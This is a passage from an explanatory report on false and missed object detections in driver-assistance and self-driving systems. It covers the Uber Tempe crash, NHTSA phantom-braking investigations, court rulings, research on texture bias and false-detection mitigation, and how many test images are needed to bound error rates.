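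Vision-language models also report objects that aren't there, so the part of the driving system that uses one could in principle send a car on a detour around a fire that doesn't exist. It is less likely to make the car brake suddenly, because Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and leaves immediate reactions to the faster part of the system.

A separate program in the car then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo added it because it believes developers can't easily understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo says the program blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Stopping on an empty road may not break a limit or risk a collision, so this check seems better suited to catching missed obstacles than false detections.

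### Braking for nothing or missing a real obstacle

Unnecessary braking is dangerous mainly because the vehicle behind may hit the car. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's summary doesn't include causes, so it is unclear from the summary how many followed a false alarm.

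A car can avoid many false alarms by requiring more evidence before it brakes, but this also delays its reaction to real obstacles. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effects of a late reaction in simulation. When the car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated that vehicle as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds later on average, and 27.3% of the runs on a simulated highway ended in a collision.

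Something similar happened in Tempe, where the Uber car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's changing assessments.

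| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
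| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, an alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

Whenever the woman's label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, and it never detected that she was crossing the road. She was really there, so this was not a false detection. The crash is also not evidence about misleading patterns in camera pictures, because the first label came from radar and the others from lidar.

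Uber had programmed its software to suppress braking because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did this when preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or changing the braking faster than the software allowed. It held back for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the operator when the suppression began, but according to the NTSB's final report, it gave no alert at that point.

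After that second, the software still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if hard braking could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay was only part of the problem, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, but with the software's limit it would still have been between 30 and 35 mph. These estimates assume that she would still have been in the car's path, although a slower car might have given her time to get clear.

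Volvo's simulations suggest this could have made a large difference. The car's original emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled partly to avoid interference between radars, would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations that varied how the woman moved, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

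The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

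After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake even if this would only soften an impact. It also shortened the one-second delay and then removed it. Uber told investigators that hard braking for false alarms had not increased. But its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, and it had changed many other parts of the system, so we can't tell from this how many false alarms the delay had prevented at 45 mph.

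## How often do cars react to things that are not there, and are patterns the cause?

Uber's test fleet was small, so even a full count of its false alarms would reveal little about cars in general. The public record for ordinary cars with driver assistance is much larger. When such a system brakes with no obstacle or other reason to slow down, drivers call it phantom braking. Owners in the United States can report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates suspected vehicle defects.

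### Tesla's phantom braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Its opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), estimated that there were 416,000 such cars and counted 354 complaints. When NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counted 1,182 complaints from owners to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or 25,900 in total without duplicates.

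Drivers typically reported that they were traveling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in the lane when the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many said it happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

All this happened while drivers were using Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. The complaints were not about automatic emergency braking, a separate system that is active whether or not cruise control is on and gives a warning when it intervenes.

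NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries and closed the case without requiring Tesla to do anything, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

A slowdown like this rarely causes a collision because the driver behind has time to react. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph loses 15 mph over two seconds, and the driver behind does not react. If the second car is following two seconds behind, the gap is about 58 metres and takes nearly ten seconds to close. At half a second behind, the gap is about 15 metres and closes in a little over three seconds. If the first car instead brakes at 7 metres per second squared, as in an emergency stop, the shorter gap closes in about two seconds.

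### Emergency braking in other vehicles

The agency's other investigations concern automatic emergency braking, and most include reports of crashes. The largest covers Honda's CR-V and Accord. NHTSA counted 1,294 consumer complaints about these cars, and 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents across all its sources. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* gives 2,876 complaints, apparently the total from all sources, including Honda's own records.

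The table also draws on three NHTSA documents: *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, about two other Honda models; a similar notice about the Volkswagen Atlas; and *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), about Daimler heavy trucks. An "engineering analysis" is the more detailed stage that follows a preliminary evaluation.

| Vehicles and model years | Number covered | Complaints to the agency | Reports from all sources | Crashes reported | Injury incidents reported | Last recorded step |
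|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | About 3 million | 1,294 | 2,876 | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis opened, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 106 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis opened, January 2025 |
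| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 44 | 187 | 1 | 4 | Engineering analysis opened, December 2024 |
| Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks, 2017–2022 | About 250,000 | 32 | 347 | 24 | 13 | Engineering analysis opened, October 2025 |

The crashes and injuries are allegations in reports that may relate to the suspected defect, and the agency has not established that false braking caused each one. One of the truck reports involves a death, although the table in the same document lists no deaths.

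The website Car Complaints listed the investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport as pending in December 2025 (*Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, 2025) and that of the Volkswagen as pending in March 2026 (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2024). Neither page listed a recall. Honda had filed 14 US safety recalls in 2026 by 16 October, according to SlashGear's *Faulty Tire Sealant Bottles Cause Honda To Recall Thousands Of Cars*. The article describes only some of them, which concern such things as tyre sealant, airbags and rear-view cameras.

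NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) concerned 6,813 Fisker Ocean cars, about which the agency had eight complaints. Fisker then went bankrupt and dismissed its staff before fully answering the agency's questions. According to The Brake Report's *Fisker Ocean AEB investigation closes*, the agency interviewed owners and read online forums, but found no clear pattern in the speeds or conditions and closed the case for lack of evidence.

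### What the counts can and cannot show

Tesla owners filed the most reports, about nine times as many as owners of the Honda CR-V and Accord, but none of the Tesla reports involved a crash. About 7% of the Daimler truck reports did. Part of this difference is probably real, since the Tesla complaints were about a moderate loss of speed under cruise control and the others were about emergency braking. But Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of its trucks' false activations were very short and reduced speed by only 5 mph. Drivers also have more reason to report a crash than a brief fright, so the share of reports that involve a crash probably overstates the danger of a typical event.

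It isn't clear how many Teslas were affected. The Honda total counts each vehicle once, even if its owner reported several events. The Tesla document lists 25,900 reports and, in a separate column, a "count of unique VIN's" (vehicle identification numbers, one per car) of 3,547. If 3,547 is the number of cars behind all the reports, each car had about seven reports on average, and the rate is about 5 cars in every 1,000, compared with 37 if every report came from a different car. The Honda rate is about 1 in 1,000, so Tesla's could be about five times or nearly 40 times as high, depending on what the 3,547 figure covers.

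Neither figure is a rate of phantom braking, because calculating one would require the agency to know how far people drove with the system on and how many events they never reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 695,000 Teslas covers 5,000 miles a year under cruise control, or about 3.5 billion miles together. If the cars brake for nothing once every 10,000 miles and drivers report one event in 100, the agency receives about 3,500 complaints a year. If the cars brake for nothing once every million miles and drivers report every event, it receives the same number, although the fault is 100 times as common in the first case.

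Publicity also changes how many people complain. NHTSA had received 99 complaints about the Teslas by the end of 2021 and 354 by the day it opened the investigation, according to the opening notice (the closing summary gives 314). Eleven weeks later, in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2022) reported 758. Only 424 more arrived in the following four years. NHTSA noted that the complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media reports. The recall was itself about phantom braking, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, so it may have prompted owners to report events they had previously ignored.

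Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce the problem, but complaints more than doubled while cars were receiving them. Many of the new complaints may have described older events, so the increase doesn't show that the updates failed. There were 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The same cars were still in use, so better software probably explains much of the decline. But owners who had already complained, or who had stopped using the feature, had less reason to write again, and the agency's summary does not separate these effects.

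Some complaints may also describe braking for something real that the driver did not notice or did not consider a threat. Honda suggested to the agency that some customers did not adequately understand the system and its limits. But many customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal.

### What courts have decided

Courts have also ruled on phantom braking, but they can decide whether a buyer is owed something without finding out what the camera responded to.

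In 2022, a court in Munich ordered Tesla to repay a customer most of the price of her roughly $115,000 Model X. Hetzner (2022), in *Tesla forced to pay back owner for $115,000 Model X crossover*, reports that Autopilot had been called a "massive danger" in city traffic. According to Hope (2022), in *Tesla Forced to Reimburse Owner Over Autopilot Problems*, the court relied on a technical report it had commissioned, which found that the car did not reliably recognise obstacles, particularly where roadworks narrowed the road. Hope also lists phantom braking among the car's problems.

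In January 2025, a court in Traunstein, also in Germany, found the Autopilot of a Model 3 defective after the car's owner had reported sudden, unexplained braking. Tesla had argued that the car was working as designed. *Tesla autopilot deemed defective by German court* (2025), which summarises a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt, calls this the first time a court had confirmed phantom braking in a Tesla. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hope's account of the Munich case, unless the Munich court based its decision on the missed obstacles alone.

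A buyer who proves such a fault may still have to keep the car. In *Zum Widerruf eines im Fernabsatz abgeschlossenen Kaufvertrags über ein Elektro-Fahrzeug* (2025), the German appeal court OLG Bamberg held that faulty digital functions, including Autopilot, allow a buyer to end the contract only for those functions.

In the United States, a class action over Honda's emergency braking went to trial in March 2026. It covered more than 100,000 drivers, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*, and Honda's lawyer told the jury that the system was not "perfect" but was not defective by industry standards. The jury rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California's consumer protection law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year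 Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* is less exact and presents the result as a complete victory for Honda. Honda also faces another proposed class action over emergency braking, and a judge allowed part of it to continue in November 2025, according to Field (2025) in *Honda Must Face Lawsuit Over Alleged Brake Defects*.

At the trial, Honda argued that no system can be perfect and that its manuals warn drivers about the limitations. This defence did not depend on denying that false braking happens, and a jury can accept it without deciding whether a particular car braked because of a shadow, a radar echo or a real vehicle in the next lane.

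### Can any of these incidents be traced to a pattern?

The best clue that patterns are a cause is the shadows mentioned in the Tesla complaints, which might have misled the cameras like the shadow mistaken for a pedestrian in the earlier example. But the closing summary does not trace any of the 25,900 reports to a particular shadow or other pattern in the picture.

It also doesn't state what share of the complaints mentioned shadows, or how often Teslas drive through shadows without braking. Both numbers are needed to judge whether shadows make braking more likely. Suppose that 60% of phantom braking happens on sunny roads with shadows. If 60% of all driving under cruise control also happens there, the shadows make no difference. If only 20% does, braking is six times as frequent per mile on those roads as elsewhere. Even then, something other than shadows could be the cause, because sunny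 roads also have glare and reflections, and drivers may use cruise control differently in good weather.

The other clue is Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched this switch, as one would expect if radar had previously helped the cars reject some of the cameras' false detections. But the switch also required new software, which could have introduced faults unrelated to misleading patterns. And complaints to the agency didn't start rising until November 2021, some months later. A comparison of cars built just before and just after the switch, driven on the same roads, would be stronger evidence, but the agency's summary doesn't include one.

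In Honda's case, the error may not have started in the camera image. Honda describes its original system as a combination of a radar behind the grille and a single camera at the top of the windscreen, and either could be at fault. In questions reproduced in American Honda's reply, the agency asked about overpasses, construction plates, debris, traffic cones, false target tracks, radio interference from other cars' radars, and slightly misaligned sensors. An overpass is a real object that the system may wrongly place in the car's path, and a steel plate can return a strong radar echo although a car can drive over it safely. Neither would be a false detection caused by texture or local shape. The agency's questions do not establish which of these causes occurred, and much of Honda's reply is blacked out or refers to confidential files.

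The Daimler investigation comes closest to isolating a cause, because the company sold the same trucks with different braking systems. Three versions of one system, Detroit Assurance, had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same model and year with another, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims. If the cause were drivers misjudging normal braking, or certain roads, both systems should have had similar claim rates, unless the companies that chose OnGuard use their trucks differently. The design of the braking system is therefore probably at fault. NHTSA says the system "may inaccurately identify an object", but does not specify which sensor makes the mistake or what it mistakes for an obstacle.

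To connect a single event with a pattern, investigators would need the pictures from just before the car braked and a record of what the software detected in them. A log of speed and brake pressure can show that the car braked but not why. Tesla gave the agency a final set of answers in October 2024. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked for the marked parts to remain secret permanently, saying that they reveal details of its software, the data its cars record and how it investigates incidents.

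## What reduces these errors, and how can a system be tested for them?

Developers can test a recognition system by changing the pictures it learns from or how it handles doubtful detections, and comparing the number of false detections before and after. Many published experiments instead measured related things, such as accuracy on damaged photographs, which limits what they show about absent objects. Public road records are also limited, because they can't show whether a pattern made a particular car brake.

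### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the label well in training, one remedy is to train them on pictures where it doesn't. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, which left the outlines mostly intact. They then trained BagNet on the repainted pictures to check that small patches were no longer enough. With 9-pixel patches, its top-5 accuracy on repainted pictures was 10.0%, compared with 70.0% when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs. ResNet-50, which can use much more of the picture at once, reached 79.0% on the repainted ones.

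They then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. The last two columns show how well Faster R-CNN detected objects when built on each version, measured by mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for detectors.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Detection, PASCAL VOC | Detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7% | 52.3% |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6% | 51.9% |
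| Both | 74.6% | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1% | 55.2% |

Training only on repainted pictures raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 percentage points and did not improve detection. Training on both kinds of picture did improve detection.

Learning from both also reduced errors on damaged photographs. ResNet-50's error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3 on ImageNet-C, a test that adds noise, blur, fog and other damage. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such gains to shape, because noise or rain easily changes a texture but leaves the outline fairly stable.

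*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) tested that explanation on 20 ImageNet classes. The study used photographs, repainted photographs, and edge drawings, which keep contours but remove surface texture. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network labelled by shape or by texture, and its average accuracy across 15 kinds of image damage.

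| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings produced four times as many shape answers as training on photographs, but slightly lower accuracy on damaged pictures. The blended pictures gave the highest accuracy with only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the preference for shape is a by-product. But 22 is still twice the figure for photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that repainting can help without increasing the preference for shape.

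They also retrained an ordinary network on repainted pictures, leaving its filters unchanged and adjusting only the numbers that scale and shift each feature map after normalisation. The number of answers that matched the object's shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had evidently already learned useful shape features but gave them little weight.

Neither study directly measured how often a network reports an object that is absent. A foggy photograph of a sheep, for example, still contains a sheep. The detection score accounts for false boxes, but low-confidence ones barely affect it, as noted in the study of missing bicycle parts.

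### Penalising texture inside the network

Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, altered the network instead of repainting its training pictures. They started with a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. During training, a program either leaves a picture unchanged or adds blur, speckled noise or a colour change. A side branch learns to identify the alteration from the network's features, and training then adjusts the main network to make the branch less accurate. The researchers hope that features that no longer respond to fine noise won't respond to fine natural textures either.

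The new design also scores classes differently. For each class, it learns five "prototypes", lists of numbers that represent typical parts. It compares them with the features at every position and averages the scores from only the best-matching half of the positions. This keeps an empty background from diluting the evidence for a small object, but it can also increase the effect of a misleading pattern. In the invented seven-by-seven grid, fabric in 25 cells produced 9% confidence in "rose" when the network averaged all 49 cells. If it averaged only the best 24, the mean score would be 9 and the confidence 89%.

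Anilkumar Girija and colleagues tested the design on the conflict pictures from Geirhos's group. Some pictures showed a shape from one of the ten classes, while others showed an unfamiliar shape, such as an elephant or an oven, with only the texture coming from one of the ten.

| Network | Texture answers, familiar shape | Texture answers, unfamiliar shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.11% | 70.33% |
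| ResNet-50 with texture penalty | 48.22% | 56.67% |
| Prototypes without texture penalty | 62.76% | 73.40% |
| Prototypes with texture penalty | 29.73% | 40.47% |
| ViT-B/16 | 39.78% | 54.67% |

ResNet-50 probably gave more texture answers for unfamiliar shapes because no known shape supported a different answer. This part of the test is especially relevant because a familiar surface on an object outside the list is a common cause of false detections. The combined design greatly reduced texture answers, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 99.06% to 98.16%.

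But the fall from 70.33% to 40.47% means only that the new network chose the class suggested by the texture less often. It still made a false detection in every one of those pictures, because an elephant has no correct label among the ten classes and the network always had to choose one. Even for familiar shapes, it named the right shape in only 29.82% of the pictures, and about 40% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. The experiment shows that the penalty weakens one misleading cue, but to avoid a false detection the network would also need a way to give no label.

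### Teaching a detector that some things are background

One old idea is to add a class for "none of these", but retraining on evolved "fooling images" showed that the class mainly catches pictures like the ones used to train it. Object detectors already treat everything outside their classes as background, so developers can train them on harder examples of background.

Wu and colleagues collected about 2,000 photographs of things that resemble a detector's classes without belonging to them. They trained existing detectors for another 20 passes on these pictures and the original ones, and penalised any box drawn in the new pictures. They then repeated the earlier test on two sets of 1,000 photographs that contained none of the known classes. The table shows the totals for both sets. The last column shows the results with an added filter that rejects a box if its features are far from those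 of familiar detections.

| Detector and training data | False boxes before | After extra training | With filter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 457 | 194 |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,797 | 963 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 1,930 | 856 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 1,393 | 765 |

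For YOLOv10 on driving scenes, the extra training lowered mAP by about one percentage point. The size of the drop depended on how closely the new pictures resembled the known classes. In a smaller comparison using descriptions of the categories, the model produced 1,344 false boxes before the extra training, with an mAP of 26.3%. Training on the closest matches reduced these to 203 false boxes and 24.6%, while training on the most distant reduced them to 334 and 25.2%.

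The earlier experiment that discarded Faster R-CNN's likely background boxes shows the loss of real objects more clearly. On driving scenes, the share of correct boxes rose from 61% to 76%, but the detector missed more than one in ten of the real objects it had found before. Many of the discarded boxes held objects that were small, partly hidden or badly lit, as a distant pedestrian at dusk might be.

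When developers know about a particular error, they may need only a few examples to reduce it. Wu and colleagues retrained the driving detector that had labelled horses as pedestrians on 100 photographs of horses. On the other 900 photographs, the number of "pedestrian" boxes fell from more than 1,000 to roughly 300. Fine-tuning the vision-language model PaliGemma on misleading pictures from the DASH search was a similar repair.

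For a car, however, treating a horse as background creates another danger. Labeling the horse "pedestrian" is a mistake, but the box still marks something in the road. If the detector stops drawing it, the planning program may not slow the car. The remedy is much better suited to patterns that the detector mistakes for objects than to unfamiliar animals, and Wu and colleagues' counts don't separate the two.

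Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) taught detectors to report unfamiliar objects under a separate label in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They used an image generator to add unusual objects to street photographs, checked the results with another detector, and trained on the added objects as an extra class. On real photographs of road obstacles, the new detector found 85.2% of the unfamiliar objects. A detector without the extra class found 25.5%, even when a box with any label counted as a find.

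The extra class also produces false detections. On those photographs, the new detector drew 474 correct boxes for unfamiliar objects and 471 false ones, compared with 144 false boxes from the older detector. But on another collection, with more varied scenes, false boxes fell from 6,772 to 1,222. The mAP for known classes fell from 42.2% to 40.6%. A car that brakes for every "unknown object" would still need other evidence, such as a lidar measurement, to check that something is there.

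### Measuring how unusual a detection is

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from the training data and, if the distance is too great, rejects the input instead of assigning it a class. Lee and colleagues developed a four-step version for bounding boxes.

1. A program averages the detector's features inside the box, at a layer before the ones built only for the known classes.
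2. It measures the distance from this average to the typical features of each known class, allowing for how much those features normally vary, and keeps the smallest distance.
3. It compares the result only with known boxes of similar size. Boxes that touch the edge of the picture form separate groups.
4. It rejects the box if fewer than about 5% of the known boxes in its group look as unusual.

The method rejected the giraffe that the detector labelled "horse" with high confidence, because it ranked in the most unusual 0.2%, but accepted a zebra that looked more like a horse.

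The new method is a clear improvement over using the highest class probability, but it still lets through many wrong boxes. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of boxes around known objects, and a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, it let through 44% and 29% of the boxes around unknown things on the two test collections. With a detector trained on driving scenes, it let through 24% and 14%. Using the highest class probability let through 72% to 81%.

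The loss can also be much larger than the 5% average for some groups of boxes. When Lee and colleagues used one threshold for boxes of every size, it rejected up to 36.6% of the known boxes in one group of driving detections. Small boxes and those at the picture's edge caused the largest discrepancies. Comparing each box only with similar boxes reduced the maximum to 5.8%. Anyone testing a rejection method should therefore report how many real objects it loses at each size and position.

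Unusual examples of known objects cause a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that a filter often scored birds with rare shapes or colours as less familiar than things that weren't birds. A threshold loose enough to keep those birds also lets more wrong boxes through.

Both groups mainly tested unfamiliar objects. If a system labels cloth "rose" because the cloth's features closely resemble those of petals, the distance to "rose" may also be small, and the filter may accept the label. Measuring how often this happens requires testing the filter on pictures of such cloth.

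### A sequence of tests

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its intended function isn't good enough for the situation. A circumstance that sets off such a hazard, such as a shadow that a detector reports as a pedestrian, is called a "triggering condition". Under the standard, developers look for these conditions, assess the possible harm, change the system where the risk is unreasonable, and test it in both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They have to define and justify their own acceptance criteria, because the standard doesn't set one error rate for every system.

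A developer who suspects a particular pattern can investigate it with five tests. The developer should first set the confidence threshold and decide what counts as an error, including whether a photograph of a painted rose counts as a rose. The test pictures should also differ from any used for repairs. For their fine-tuning experiment, Augustin and colleagues set aside one whole cluster of similar pictures for each object, which is safer than dividing near-duplicates between training and testing.

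A test can start with photographs that contain the pattern but not the object, chosen without using a network. For the rose, these could show crumpled red silk, with photographs of smooth red silk and real roses for comparison. If the system reports roses only in the crumpled silk, the folds are contributing to the error. If it reports them in both kinds of silk, the colour or the fabric itself may be enough to cause the error. If it reports none in the silk but also misses the real roses, it now reports roses too rarely.

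The next test uses a photograph of a real rose with the bloom edited out and the stem and leaves left in place. If the system still reports a bloom, the remaining parts or the setting are enough to cause the error, and petal texture can't be the cause. Editing out a leaf from other copies would show whether traces of editing affect the answer. The original photographs matter as much as the edited ones, because a detector that never finds a part makes no errors when the part is missing. The results also depend on the score threshold for counting a detection. In the case of the missing drain hole, Guo and colleagues report that OWLv2 gave the wrong hole a score of 0.2, which is above 0.1, one of its recommended thresholds.

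The third test shows the system 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 copies of a rose-like motif, all the same size. In a classifier, confidence that rises steadily with the number of copies suggests that the system is adding up evidence from separate patches. If one copy gives high confidence and more add little, a single local match is enough. If confidence falls as copies are added, the system may be using the overall arrangement. A detector that draws more boxes with unchanged scores is repeating the same local error. Because extra copies also cover more of the picture, the developer should also test one large copy with the same total area. The motif must not be a recognisable rose, because the label would then be reasonable, as it was for the bottle "textures" in the conflict test.

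In the fourth test, the tester cuts the pictures that caused false detections into tiles and shuffles them, using large tiles first and then small ones. A label that remains with the small tiles must come from something that fits inside a tile, or from colour. If the label disappears once the tiles are smaller than the folds, the system probably needs a larger contour. Drawing the same grid lines on an unshuffled copy checks whether the cuts themselves changed the answer.

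A system can be tested on shuffled photographs of real objects. Mummadi and colleagues took photographs that all their networks had classified correctly, cut each into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled the pieces. A network trained on photographs still got 31.2% right, while one trained with edge drawings got 11.2%. High accuracy on this test means that small pieces may be enough for a label, but only tests on pictures without the object can show that those pieces cause false detections.

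The last test uses video in which the pattern stays in view while the camera, light or distance changes. It should record how long each false detection lasts and, for a car, whether the planning program responds. Waiting for later frames to confirm a detection will help only if the false detections are brief, and videos of real objects will show how much delay it adds.

### How many pictures are enough?

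Suppose a system makes an error on a share p of all pictures of a certain kind. The chance that it makes none on n independent pictures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With no errors in 300 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 pictures without an error. If one error turns up, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of pictures, and the same target needs about 474,000 pictures. For very small samples, the exact formula is better. Subtracting the spurious feature with SpuFix removed every "flagpole" error on ten photographs of flags, but with only ten pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

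Testing a known pattern separately can save a lot of work. For example, if a system makes no errors on 300 varied pictures of silk with misleading folds, the upper bound on its error rate for such silk is 1%. If such silk appears in one of every 1,000 pictures the system receives, the upper bound on errors from silk is 1 in 100,000 pictures overall. This calculation requires knowing how common the silk is, and it doesn't cover patterns that nobody thought to test. Estimating the total error rate still requires a large random sample of pictures from the conditions in which people will use the system.

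The calculation also assumes that each picture gives the system a new chance to fail. Neighbouring video frames show almost the same pattern from almost the same position, so if the first frame causes no error, the next probably won't either. A common approximation for the number of independent pictures that a set of videos is worth is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each video, and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same video. Take 1,000 videos of 300 frames each, or 300,000 frames in total. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth only about 1,100 independent pictures. If none contains an error, the upper bound is about 0.27%, which is 270 times the target of 1 in 100,000.

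Even this is too optimistic if many of the videos show the same curtain or the same stretch of road. It is simpler and safer to count each separate place or object once, however many frames it fills, and to report the share that produced at least one false detection. Filming the same curtain for another hour would then not increase the sample size.
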